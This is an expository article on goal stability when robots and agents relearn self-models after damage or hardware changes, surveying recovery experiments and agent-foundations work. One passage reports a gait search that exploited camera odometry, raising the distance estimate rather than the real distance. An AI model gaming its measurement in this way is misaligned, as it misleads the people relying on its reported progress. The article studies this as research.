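# Whether an Agent's Goals Stay Stable When It Relearns a Model of Its Own Changed Body or Architecture

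## The agent, its self-model and four meanings of a stable goal

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring something about. Its substrate is all the machinery it runs on and acts through, such as a body, sensors, motors, memory, processors and software architecture. The substrate can change, as when wheels wear down, a robot loses a leg, or an operator moves a program to different hardware. Some of the agent's information about the effects of its actions is then wrong, and it has to relearn those effects. Goal stability under relearning is the question of whether the agent still pursues what it pursued before, and whether it keeps to the same limits while it relearns.

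People use "the goal stayed the same" to mean four different things, and one can be true while another is false. Asking whether an agent's goals stay stable when it relearns its self-model is therefore asking four separate questions.

### The parts of an agent

*The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) identifies four components of a decision-making agent that researchers in psychology, economics, control theory and AI all recognise, usually under different names. Perception condenses the stream of observations into a summary of the current situation. The policy maps that summary to an action. The value function estimates how much reward will follow, where reward is the number the agent tries to accumulate. The transition model predicts the situation each available action would lead to.

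The self-model is the part of those predictions about the agent's own substrate, such as how far one wheel turn carries a cart, how long a computation takes, or which limb moves when a motor runs. Roboticists often use the term more narrowly. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines it as a general description of a robot's shape and structure that the robot can obtain whenever it needs to, without human help.

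*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives exact definitions of the remaining terms. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a function from histories to the next action. A belief gives, for any history and action, the probability of each possible next percept. A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. "Objective" is a looser term that covers a utility function, a reward signal or a plain target such as a temperature to hold.

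A constraint is a condition the agent must never violate, whatever it would gain by doing so. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep changing after deployment, combines a constraint with penalties in one formula. The quantity to maximise is task utility minus a penalty for changing faster than anyone can verify and a penalty for losing old skills. The formula separately requires the robot's state to lie in a safe set at every step. Enough utility can outweigh the penalties, but no amount allows the robot to leave the safe set.

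The boundary between an agent and its environment is partly a matter of convention. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, places a robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware in the environment. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, and so does the computation of reward, because it defines the task. Under this convention, a worn wheel is a change in the environment, and the goal cannot change. The convention works for studying learning, but it is less helpful for a real machine that stores its goal as a number of motor turns, because that goal is defined partly in terms of the machine's body.

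### Re-identification, and two kinds of change

Engineers call estimating a model from data "system identification". Re-identification means estimating the self-model again after the substrate has changed. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes self-modelling as an extension of classical system identification, and contrasts it with methods that search directly for a policy that works on the damaged body without modelling the damage.

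Relearning a body poses a problem that relearning a room does not. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the body is both the thing that changes and the source of the measurements that would reveal the change. Actuator wear or a drifting sensor shows up only as slightly worse performance, which could equally come from a slippery floor.

How hard it is to relearn a self-model depends on whether its old form still fits. A parametric change alters the numbers in the self-model but leaves its variables and connections as they were. A structural change alters which variables, parts or connections the self-model has to contain. In *A Generalized Framework for Autonomous Calibration of Wheeled Mobile Robots*, Nutalapati, Arora and colleagues (2020) write the motion of a two-wheeled robot as a known function of a few unknown numbers, chiefly the two wheel radii and the axle length. Forward speed, for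 instance, is half the sum of each wheel's radius times its rate of turning. Ordinary wear changes the radii, and fitting the function again recovers them. But when they deformed a wheel until it was no longer round, there was no radius to estimate, and they had to replace the formula with a far more flexible statistical model fitted to the motion data. The robot still had all the same parts, so whether a change counts as structural depends on the model as much as on the damage.

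*Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) tested both kinds of identification on a single four-legged robot. The robot held a series of random poses while the researchers recorded its tilt, foot contacts and belly height. In the parametric version, the program knew how the parts fitted together and estimated eight leg-part lengths from four poses. In the structural version, it also had to work out which part attached to which, on what side, and how each joint turned. Even with three times as many candidate models and nine poses, only one run in ten recovered all twelve of the attachment details the researchers scored. The experiment is small and old, but the difference is in the expected direction, because there are many more ways to be wrong about structure.

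The same distinction applies to software agents. Suppose a program's self-model says that each planning step takes half a second. If an operator moves the program to a slower machine where a step takes two seconds, the change is parametric. If the operator instead gives it a permanent memory store, the change is structural, because the self-model has no variable for what the store contains or for the later effects of writing to it. Code does not wear down with use, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude from this that software has no counterpart to bodily change. However, the machine a program runs on and the tools around it can change.

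### A cart with worn wheels

A cart must travel 10 m along a corridor. Its wheels have a radius of 0.10 m, so one turn carries it 2π × 0.10 ≈ 0.628 m, and 10 m takes 15.9 turns. Its only sensor is a turn counter on the axle. The wheels then wear down to a radius of 0.08 m, so one turn carries the cart only 0.503 m.

Suppose the engineer stored the goal as 15.9 turns. The cart makes 15.9 turns and stops at 8.0 m.

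Suppose the engineer stored "10 m" instead. Reaching 10 m now takes 19.9 turns, but the cart still calculates with the old radius, so it makes 15.9 turns and also stops at 8.0 m. By its own estimate, it has reached 10 m. Someone watching the corridor could not tell the two carts apart.

Once both carts have the correct radius, the cart with the goal in metres computes 19.9 turns and reaches its target. The cart with the goal in turns has an equally good self-model and can predict to the centimetre that it will stop at 8.0 m, but it still stops there. Further study of its wheels will not help, because its self-model is already right and the mistake is in the goal.

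Real vehicles use the same arithmetic as the cart. *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?* (Le Gentil, Lisus and Barfoot, 2025) tracks a car's position with a wheel encoder and a gyroscope. It computes distance as 2πr times the number of turns and notes that accuracy depends linearly on the assumed radius r. The cart's 20% loss of radius is exaggerated for illustration. In the paper, using calibration data about three years old reduced accuracy only a little on good roads.

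Neither cart could have discovered the wear with its counter alone. The counter reads 15.9 whatever the radius is, so every reading agrees with the old self-model. The cart needs a measurement that does not depend on the wheel. Le Gentil and colleagues fitted the radius against satellite and inertial positioning, and Nutalapati and colleagues used a laser scanner. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a walking robot that identifies its damage from an onboard motion sensor, so the sensor does not have to observe the robot's surroundings.

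Constraints have the same problem, but whether it causes harm depends on the direction of the change. If the engineer stored the cart's speed limit of 1 m/s as 1.59 turns per second, worn wheels make the cart slower than it needs to be, which is harmless, but replacement wheels with a radius of 0.12 m let it reach 1.2 m/s. The error is larger for the program on the slower machine. If its ten-second deadline is stored as "twenty steps", it will now run for forty seconds without registering a violation.

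### Four things "stable" can mean

The stored specification may be unchanged, in the sense that the same symbols sit in memory. It may still refer to the same thing in the world. It may still rank outcomes in the same order. And the agent may still achieve it. The carts, after the wear, come out like this:

| Goal and self-model | Specification unchanged | Refers to the same place | Ranks stopping places as before | Stops at 10 m |
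|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, old radius | yes | no | no | no (8.0 m) |
| Turns, relearned radius | yes | no | no | no (8.0 m) |
| Metres, old radius | yes | yes | yes | no (8.0 m) |
| Metres, relearned radius | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The two carts behave identically until new evidence arrives, but they respond to it differently. A measurement of the true wheel radius changes how one cart converts metres into turns and changes nothing for the other. One could object to the third row that if a cart's only access to distance is a turn counter, its "metre" is simply a label for 1.59 turns. The reply is that what a goal refers to depends on how the goal would respond to correction. On this view, watching behaviour before the correction cannot settle the question. Reference can also fail outright. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed agents that compute utility from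 a learned model, with the goal given as a description to match against that model, and conceded that the description may match nothing in it. An agent in that position fails or keeps searching.

The table leaves some combinations out. A specification can change while everything else holds: rewrite 10 m as 1,000 cm and nothing happens. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue less obvious rewrites of this sort. One is potential shaping, which replaces a reward R(s, a, s′), for going from state s to state s′ by action a, with

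R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state (zero at states where the task ends). Along a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, apart from the one at the start. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) spells out, every policy starting from a given state s loses the same amount, Φ(s), and so the order of policies survives even though the individual rewards may look nothing like the originals.

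An agent's ranking of outcomes can change while its goal still refers to the same things. Suppose a cart loses 5 points for each metre it falls short of 10 m and 1 point for each unit of charge it uses. Finishing on six units scores −6 and stopping at 9 m on two units scores −7, so the cart finishes. If an update lowers the penalty per metre to 3, stopping at 9 m scores −5 and the cart stops there, though its goal still refers to the same corridor and battery. Reference can also change while the ranking stays the same. If a robot told to stand where its light sensor reads highest gets a replacement sensor that responds to heat, its goal now refers to warmth, but it ranks every spot in the room as before, as long as the lamp is the only warm thing there. An agent can also achieve the original goal when its goal is stable in none of the other senses. For example, a memory fault could change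 the cart's target from 10 m to 12 m, but a wall at the 10 m mark would still stop it where its designer wanted.

A rewrite of the reward function that looked harmless on the old body may change the agent's behaviour on the new one. Skalse and colleagues show that some rewrites are harmless only under particular dynamics, meaning the rule for what each action leads to. For example, the reward for an impossible transition can take any value without affecting behaviour. If two reward functions differ only in the value they assign to jumping a ditch, they are in practice the same goal for a robot that cannot jump it. They stop being the same goal once the robot has legs strong enough to make the jump.

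An unchanged specification is the easiest of these facts to check, since it only requires comparing two files, but a designer learns the least from it. Everitt and colleagues' utility function, u, takes histories of actions and percepts as input. For a robot, these are motor commands and sensor readings, so a guarantee that u stays the same covers only how it scores histories of those commands and readings.

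### Where the question comes up

The question arises in robotics because machines wear out and break, and some can recover. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a robot that lost part of a leg, revised its self-model and found another way to walk. The researchers gave it the goal of moving forward, which was never open to revision.

Control engineers met the problem in the 1950s with aircraft, whose behaviour varies so much across flight conditions that a controller with fixed settings works only in some of them. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) defines the task as choosing inputs so that the output of a partly unknown system follows a given command signal. The adaptation rule adjusts the controller's parameters according to the error and leaves the command unchanged. The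 specification is therefore stable by design, and the only difficulty is meeting it. Sutton finds that most disciplines today likewise treat the goal as a signal that originates outside the agent's direct control.

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, drops that assumption. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and never has to think about changing, with an agent made of the same material as its world. The second kind of agent may be able to rewrite itself, and its goal is a physical part that can change like any other. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between an agent keeping its own goals and building a successor that shares them.

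Yet most theoretical work assumes that the agent's body doesn't change. Everitt and colleagues let an agent replace its policy or utility function at any time, but assume that what it perceives doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens to a goal when the agent replaces the model in which the goal was defined, but treated the agent's sensors and motors as fixed. The paper's closing pages list the case where the sensors and motors are also replaced as a topic for future work.

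## How a damaged robot relearns its body

Roboticists test recovery by removing a robot's leg or cutting the power to a motor, keeping the task the same, and comparing the robot's performance before and after it adapts. Recovery methods fall into two families, which Avtges and colleagues contrast. Self-modelling first relearns a model of the body, while control adaptation searches directly for movements that succeed on the damaged body.

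With self-modelling, a designer can combine the self-model's predictions with any objective, so the objective stays separate from what the robot learns. Control adaptation, by contrast, needs a definition of success from the start, because the robot mostly learns how well various movements score on that definition.

### Finding the damage by experiment

The four-legged robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson damaged in 2006 had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. None of its sensors could directly detect a missing piece of leg, so the robot had to infer its shape from how its body tilted when it moved.

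The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded its tilt. A program then searched for 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated robot with a particular arrangement of parts, that would have tilted in the same way. Many bodies could produce the same reading, so the program searched for the movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most. The robot carried out that movement, and the program revised the candidates to fit the new reading. After 16 cycles, the program used the most accurate candidate to optimise a gait in simulation.

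The robot looks for movements on which its candidate models disagree because the results help it choose between them. Suppose two candidates are identical except that one has a shorter left leg. If the robot raises its right leg, both might predict a tilt of 5 degrees, and the reading cannot distinguish them. If the robot pushes down with its left leg, one might predict 4 degrees and the other 11, and the reading will count against one of them. Bongard and Lipson looked back on the project in *Evolved Machines Shed Light on Robustness and Resilience* (2014) and noted that these movements look random from a distance, although the program selects them carefully.

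To test whether the selection helped, the researchers compared it with two variants that moved at random. One fitted its models once, after all 16 movements, and the other refitted them after each movement. Each variant had 30 runs before the damage and 30 after. Each run used 16 physical movements and roughly 250,000 internal simulations, or nearly 300,000 after the damage.

| | Random movements, one fit at the end | Random movements, refitted each time | Movements chosen for disagreement |
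|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the correct arrangement of parts, before damage | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mean model error, before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the broken leg's length, after damage | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Each method had only 30 runs, so chance could explain the gap between thirteen successes and seven or eight. The errors in centimetres are better evidence, because they differ by far more than the scatter between runs can explain. The broken leg was 9.7 cm long, so an average error of 5.60 cm means the estimates of its length were badly wrong. Refitting after every random movement made almost no difference before the damage, which suggests that the benefit came from choosing the movements well.

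A robot cannot compare its self-model with its true shape, so it needs another way to judge the model's accuracy. Bongard and colleagues found that runs whose candidate self-models still disagreed at the end tended to have larger errors. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.425 across 30 runs. Disagreement is therefore a usable but weak warning, since all the candidates can agree on the same wrong body. The researchers started the damage experiments with the self-model from the run whose candidates agreed most. More than half of the runs had not found the right arrangement of parts, so the robot began the damage test with a better self-model than a typical run would have produced.

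The damage test was also narrower than the first stage, in which the program had to work out how the robot's parts were arranged. After the lower part of one leg broke off, the program kept that arrangement and re-estimated only the sizes of the limbs. Bongard and Lipson's later account describes a robot whose self-model can keep changing in structure after an injury, but the 2006 damage experiment did not test that.

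Bongard and Lipson describe three separate optimisers. The first scores self-models by how well they reproduce the sensor data, the second scores test movements by how much the self-models disagree about them, and the third scores gaits by forward motion, the objective the researchers set. The robot's tilt sensors cannot measure distance, so the program can score a gait only by how far the self-model moves. Once the self-model includes the broken leg, the old gait scores badly and the gait optimiser replaces it. The robot changes its behaviour because the same scoring rule is now applied to a different self-model.

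The intact robot showed a clear forward trend with 30 optimised gaits but not with 30 random ones, although the real distances differed from the predicted ones. After the damage, it found a compensating gait and moved forward again.

### Recovering without a diagnosis

In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) objected that a robot can waste time improving parts of its self-model that don't affect the task. They added that a gait optimised on an accurate self-model may still fail on the real robot, because simulations handle friction and slipping poorly. Their method, T-Resilience, keeps the self-model of the undamaged robot and learns which of its predictions are no longer accurate.

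Take a six-legged robot that has lost a middle leg. The old self-model is wrong about any gait that puts weight on that leg, but it is still roughly right about a gait that would have held the leg in the air. Each time the robot tries a gait c, the program records the mismatch

|F_self(c) − F_real(c)|,

where F_self is the forward distance that the self-model predicts and F_real is the distance that the robot's own camera system measures. A statistical model learns to predict this mismatch from the pattern of foot contacts. The search then favours gaits that combine a long predicted distance with a small predicted mismatch. The robot ends up avoiding its damaged parts without ever identifying them.

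One run covered 1,000 generations of 100 simulated gaits. Every 40 generations, the robot physically tried one gait for three seconds, for a total of 25 tests in about 20 minutes. The researchers did five runs in each of six conditions, ranging from no damage to the loss of two legs. A standard gait carried the intact robot 78 cm in three seconds and the damaged robot 26 cm at best. With T-Resilience, the damaged robot's median distance was 30 to 65 cm, depending on the damage.

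The team also ran its own version of Bongard and colleagues' method on this robot. Each run took about 250 minutes, and none produced a working gait in any of the four conditions. The method failed even on the undamaged robot, largely because gaits that worked in simulation did not work in reality. That problem is separate from whether diagnosis is worthwhile, so the comparison is weaker evidence against self-modelling than it first appears.

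T-Resilience performed worst when the robot lost a hind leg. About half of the test gaits tipped the robot over, and the method did not significantly outperform a simple local search, which makes small changes to a gait and keeps those that help. The old self-model had become too inaccurate to guide the search. For damage this severe, Koos and colleagues suggest re-identifying the body first and then running T-Resilience on the new self-model. Skipping re-identification seems worthwhile as long as most of the old self-model is still accurate.

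Here too the researchers set the objective, forward displacement, and nothing in the recovery process altered it. But the robot could only estimate its displacement, using software that infers movement from camera images. In several experiments, the local search found gaits that made this software greatly overestimate the distance. The researchers wanted the search to increase the distance, but it was increasing the estimate. T-Resilience mostly avoided such gaits because their estimates were far from the self-model's predictions and so counted as large mismatches. The self-model was therefore a useful check on the measurement of the goal, even though it was outdated. The final distances are reliable because an external motion-capture system recorded them.

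Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, did most of the search before the damage. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, begins by building a map of different ways to walk. The map classifies each gait by the share of time each of the robot's six feet spends on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait. A program repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes it at random, simulates the new gait on the undamaged robot and keeps it if it is the fastest of its type so far. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held around 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

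When performance drops, the robot tries a promising gait from the map and corrects the other predictions in light of the result. The corrected prediction for a gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(observed − predicted),

where P(x) is the speed stored in the map and the bracket lists the errors found in the tests so far. The vector k holds the similarity of x to each tested gait, and the matrix K holds the similarities of the tested gaits to one another. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for some gait and the robot manages only 0.10. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 to the failed one and a stored speed of 0.29 drops by 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, to 0.13 m/s. A very different gait with a stored speed of 0.25 keeps its prediction, and the robot tries that one next. One bad test can rule out a whole group of gaits that rely on the same leg. The search stops when the best speed measured so far is at least 90%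 of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

The researchers tested this method 240 times on a physical robot. Across four kinds of damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to find a new gait. Damage had slowed a standard gait to between 0.03 and 0.05 m/s. With the new gaits, the robot walked at a median of 0.24 m/s with one leg shortened by half and 0.17 m/s with two legs missing. The intact robot reached 0.32 m/s using the same method.

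After the damage, the robot's objective is still to travel as far as possible in a set direction in five seconds. Only the estimate of what its body can do has fallen. Failed tests lower the predicted speeds, so the stopping rule accepts a speed that it would have rejected when the robot was intact. When the researchers gave the robot a makeshift leg repair, the same objective and stopping rule led to 0.30 m/s.

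People did much to keep that objective meaningful. The designers chose the performance measure, and in the simplest version of the method, a user decides how large a drop should trigger the search. Some damage made the robot flip over, and the camera software could then report several metres of travel, so Cully and colleagues counted any reading below zero or above two metres as zero. They also tested an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Under 14 kinds of damage, it usually recovered in under 30 seconds. For the arm, the designers changed the measure between the two stages. They built the map by rewarding postures whose joint angles varied little, and after the damage they scored attempts by distance to the target.

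Avtges and colleagues say that self-modelling needs a lot of data but produces a model that general-purpose control methods can use. Control adaptation can do very well on a well-defined task, but it often relies on the damaged robot behaving much like the old simulation. If the task changed, for example from walking fast to using little energy, a map of walking speeds would not show which gait to use, but an accurate self-model could still help.

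### Reshaping the body to suit the controller

A damaged robot can also recover by changing its body and leaving its controller alone. Kriegman, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots*, simulated a soft four-legged robot made of 140 inflatable cubes. The robot moves by swelling and shrinking the cubes in rhythm, and its controller sets each cube's timing.

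The researchers optimised 20 controllers for the intact robot and then applied nine amputations, from half a leg to three quarters of the body. For each combination, one copy of the robot kept its damaged shape and relearned the timing, while another kept the old timing and changed the resting sizes of its remaining cubes. Reshaping often worked better than relearning and never worked worse. After the loss of all four legs, the search usually inflated parts of the torso into new legs, and these robots moved significantly faster than the original. The objective was distance travelled in any direction, with no requirement for legs. The researchers also built the robot in silicone, but it only partly took on the intended shapes and did not walk.

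Unlike relearning, changing the body can make a goal or command written in terms of the old body work again. An accurate self-model could not help the cart that stored its goal as 15.9 turns, but a new set of 0.10 m wheels would bring it to the 10 m mark again. This works reliably only if the new body restores the old effects of each command. Kriegman and colleagues selected shapes for distance alone, so the same timing could carry the reshaped robot in a different direction.

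### Recovery experiments in 2026

Recent self-modelling is much faster, at least for bodies that suit it. Avtges and colleagues built a soft robotic wrist from plastic lattice tubes that lengthen when a motor twists them. A lattice has a limited number of struts, so the researchers could list 54 places to cut or burn a tube. They collected about six hours of data from intact and damaged tubes and trained a neural network to predict the forces on a tube from its position and damage. After new damage, the program calculates the network's predictions for 30 representative damage states chosen by the researchers and finds the weighted combination that best fits fresh measurements.

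Adapting a single tube took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection, and reduced the force-sensing error by an average of 87%. Cutting a strut changes the tube's structure, but the method can treat this as a parametric change because only the weights remain unknown. The method requires preparation beforehand and a trustworthy reference during adaptation, such as a separate force sensor or an object of known weight.

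The researchers attached the wrist to a robot arm and had the arm trace a curved surface, guided only by the wrist's estimates of force. The intact wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. With one tube burned and another cut, it lost contact and failed the task. After adapting, it averaged 85% again over three trials. The researchers defined the task, and the adaptation changed only the force estimates.

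In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) tested how much a robot can recover without a diagnosis or a map prepared in advance. The benchmark disables a fifth of the actuators in simulated soft robots with varied bodies, then gives each robot nine trials to adjust the timing of its movements. The robot keeps its best gait, which may be the one it started with. Each of the 75 bodies set aside for the final test was given two patterns of damage, and 69 improved under both. Among the bodies that had lost reward, the method recovered 66.3% of their combined loss, but the median body recovered only 42.1% of its own.

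The reward came from a standard simulated walking task and stayed fixed. It did not account for wear on the body. Of the 69 robots that improved, 50 stretched their structure more than before, although the average increase was small. When Zhang accepted only gaits that added no strain, just under half of the average gain remained. A robot can therefore recover well on a fixed objective while doing worse on something the objective leaves out.

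Zhang's simulator returned the robot to its starting position before each trial, but a damaged robot in the field has to start each attempt wherever the last one ended. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, studied this harder case in 108 simulated tasks with a six-legged robot. In each task the robot lost a leg, lost the end of a leg, or had a leg's joints lock. Kim fixed the objective as the fourth root of the product of four scores, each between 0 and 1, for speed, path-keeping, energy use and stability. A gait that does very badly on one of these therefore gets a low overall score, even if it does well on the others.

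Kim measured success in two ways. Final quality is the score of the chosen gait over three seconds once the search has ended. The recovery summary also counts how well the robot moved while it was searching:

(q₁ + … + q_K + (11 − K) × q_F) / 11,

where q₁ to q_K are the average scores during K trials, with at most ten trials, and q_F is the final quality. Suppose a robot scores 0.10 and 0.20 in two trials and then settles on a gait worth 0.50. Its summary is (0.30 + 9 × 0.50) / 11 ≈ 0.44. If it had needed ten trials averaging 0.15 to find the same gait, the summary would be 0.18.

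Compared with a robot that kept its old gait, Kim's method raised final quality by 0.086 on average, but it raised the summary by only 0.009, which is indistinguishable from zero. With locked joints, it raised final quality by 0.098 and lowered the summary by 0.035, although the data are also compatible with no decrease. The old gait still worked fairly well with locked joints, so the robot lost some performance every time it tried another gait. The robot's objective is the same either way, but whether it has "recovered" depends on whether its owner cares about the rest of the mission or the next half-minute.

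In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) had robots detect the change and decide when to stop adapting. Each agent uses a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations and rewards, and compares its predictions with what happens over the next 15 steps. If the error moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, the agent starts retraining both the world model and the policy, using experience generated by the world model to train the policy. The world model covers the body and its surroundings together, so the agent can adapt without determining whether a motor has weakened or the floor has become slippery.

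In one test, a simulated two-legged walker had to stay upright and walk forward. The researchers halved the gear ratio of one randomly chosen joint, and the walker began to fall over. In under 10,000 steps, about two minutes of simulated time, most of the measurements were returning to their earlier values. Averaged over ten runs, the reward ended slightly below its old level because the walker still tripped occasionally. A simulated four-legged robot with a weakened hind leg also regained a stable walk, after about four minutes on average. However, Domberg and Schildbach show another run in which the learning never settled and the program ended the attempt.

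The researchers also used a physical model car, rewarding it for forward speed and penalizing it for hitting the track boundary. The controller needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the car. When the researchers put socks on the rear wheels, the reward dropped by around 20%, and the car learned to drive a little more slowly to avoid slipping. It slowed down because driving fast was no longer the best way to earn the same reward.

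Trial and error is harder for heavy robots, which cannot rely on the quick corrective movements that smaller ones make. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to help a 68 kg four-legged robot cope with motors that lose power. During training, the part of the system that evaluates actions receives extra information that the controller lacks. The controller learns to reconstruct a summary of that information from the robot's internal sensors and adjusts its step frequency accordingly, without using a separate strategy for each faulty leg. The approach falls between the two families because the summary serves partly as a self-model but is not an explicit diagnosis. The researchers tested the controller in simulation on uneven ground and on the real robot on flat ground.

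### The objective was never at risk

| Experiment | Objective that people supplied | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bongard, Zykov and Lipson | Forward travel | Accuracy of the self-model; movement of the real robot |
| Koos and colleagues | Forward distance in 3 seconds | Distance, by external motion capture |
| Cully and colleagues, walking robot | Distance in a set direction in 5 seconds | Speed, recovery time and number of trials |
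| Kriegman and colleagues | Distance in any direction | Simulated distance relative to before the damage |
| Avtges and colleagues | Contact with a curved surface | Force-sensing error; share of the path in contact |
| Zhang | Reward from a standard walking task | Reward regained; strain on the body |
| Kim | Combined score for speed, path, energy and stability | Final quality; recovery summary |
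| Domberg and Schildbach | Reward for walking or driving | Reward; prediction error |

In every experiment in the table, people chose the objective and the recovery process could not change it. The experiments are good evidence that damaged robots can regain much of their competence at a fixed objective. But none of them could have shown the objective drifting, so they don't tell us whether it would survive if the robot relearned it too.

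The researchers also made the problem easier by choosing objectives that do not depend on the details of the body. A metre of forward travel is the same distance for a robot with six legs as for one with four. This is like storing the goal of the cart with worn wheels in metres.

Domberg and Schildbach's agents come closest to an exception, because their policies train on rewards predicted by a world model that itself changes after the damage. In the experiments, the reward function stayed the same, and real rewards from it kept correcting those predictions. Domberg and Schildbach leave experiments that change the reward function to future work.

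## How the goal is read through the new self-model

In the recovery experiments, people fixed the objective in advance, but the robot still needed an estimate of how far it had walked or how far a planned gait would carry it. An agent can get that estimate from a simulation inside its self-model, a sensor that does not depend on the damaged part, an external reward signal, or a neural network trained to predict reward. Relearning the self-model affects each of these sources differently.

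| Where the agent evaluates the goal | Example for a walking robot | What relearning changes |
|---|---|---|
| In the self-model's simulation | The simulated body moves 0.4 m | The score of every planned gait |
| With an independent sensor | An overhead camera measures 0.4 m | Nothing, if the sensor still works |
| From a reward signal | An outside computer sends the number 0.4 | Predictions of the signal, but not the signal |
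| With a learned reward predictor | A network turns the world model's internal state into 0.4 | The predictor's input, and so perhaps its output |

### Scoring plans inside the self-model

The four-legged robot that lost part of a leg in 2006 used this kind of evaluation. Relearning the model of its body changed the score of every simulated gait but not the scoring rule.

An agent can use a new self-model to evaluate its goal only if the model contains the quantity that the goal is about. The robot learned from tilt readings, and its builders could have fitted a neural network that predicts tilt from motor commands. They pointed out that it is hard to reward such a model for moving forward, because it predicts only orientation and not distance. Their explicit simulation included the lengths and positions of the robot's limbs, so a program could calculate distance from it, although no sensor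 had measured distance. Two self-models can therefore fit the same data equally well even if only one of them can be used to evaluate the goal.

This arrangement's weakness is that nothing compares the simulated distance with the real one. That is why the cart with worn wheels, whose goal was set in metres, stopped short.

Hibbard extended the idea from a simulated body to any learned model of the world. The agent takes the model q that best explains its history h and computes

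u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over z, the possible histories of the model's hidden states. Each round of relearning can replace q, and the agent then has to match the goal's description to the parts of a different model. Hibbard accepts that the match may change as learning continues.

A toy example in the paper shows how a change of body could do this. The environment has three yes-or-no variables, s, r and v, and the agent has sensors for s and v. It earns utility when its action equals "the environment variable that is not observed", which is r in the learned model. If we extend the example so that a repair connects the v sensor to r instead, the same description picks out v, which in this environment is the value r had one step earlier. If the v sensor fails altogether, both r and v fit the description, so the goal no longer has a definite target. The agent's new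 model may be perfectly accurate in both cases.

### Independent sensors and reward signals

A sensor unaffected by the damage lets the agent judge outcomes without its self-model. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) includes a task that transfers skills from a three-link robot arm to a four-link one. The reward depends on the position of the arm's tip, so the same reward applies to both arms even though their states and actions have different dimensions. A camera could measure that position directly on either arm, but joint sensors give it only through a formula for the arm's geometry, which is part of the self-model.

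A sensor that does not depend on the body can still be inaccurate. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) studies goals stated as sequences of events. A reward machine, a small program that tracks which events have happened, gives 1 for success, −1 for a dead end and 0 while the task is unfinished. The agent never observes the events directly. In one version, each sensor has a 99% chance of detecting an event that occurs and a 1% chance of reporting one that does not, and the agent does not revise these probabilities as it learns.

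Suppose an event has a 10% chance of having occurred when such a sensor fires. The agent should then believe in it with probability

(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92.

If a knock makes the sensor fire falsely 10% of the time, the correct answer drops to 0.52, but an agent that still uses the old figures calculates 0.92. Relearning how its legs work will not fix this, because the error is in its model of the sensor.

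An agent that receives a reward signal does not have to evaluate outcomes itself. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a signal lets an agent cope with a complete change of sensors. They trained policies whose only inputs are past rewards and actions. These policies can still locate a target. For example, if the reward rises as the agent gets closer, and a step to the right lowers it, the target is to the left. One policy learned a racing game seen from above and then drove in a three-dimensional version without retraining. The change of view did not affect it because its inputs were still only past rewards and actions.

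In three tasks, the policies reached 95%, 66% and 70% of the performance of policies with full information. However, one number per step gives little information. In the simplest task, moving a point to a target, the policy earned 99% of the maximum reward in one dimension and 57% in six.

Byrd and colleagues deliberately kept the physics, actions and reward the same, so they tested new sensors on an unchanged body. They also needed a reward that varies informatively almost everywhere. The racing game's own reward was too sparse, so they replaced it with exp(−d) × cos θ, where d is the distance to the next waypoint and θ is the heading error. A simulator gives exact values for d and θ, but for a real robot, somebody has to provide an instrument to measure them.

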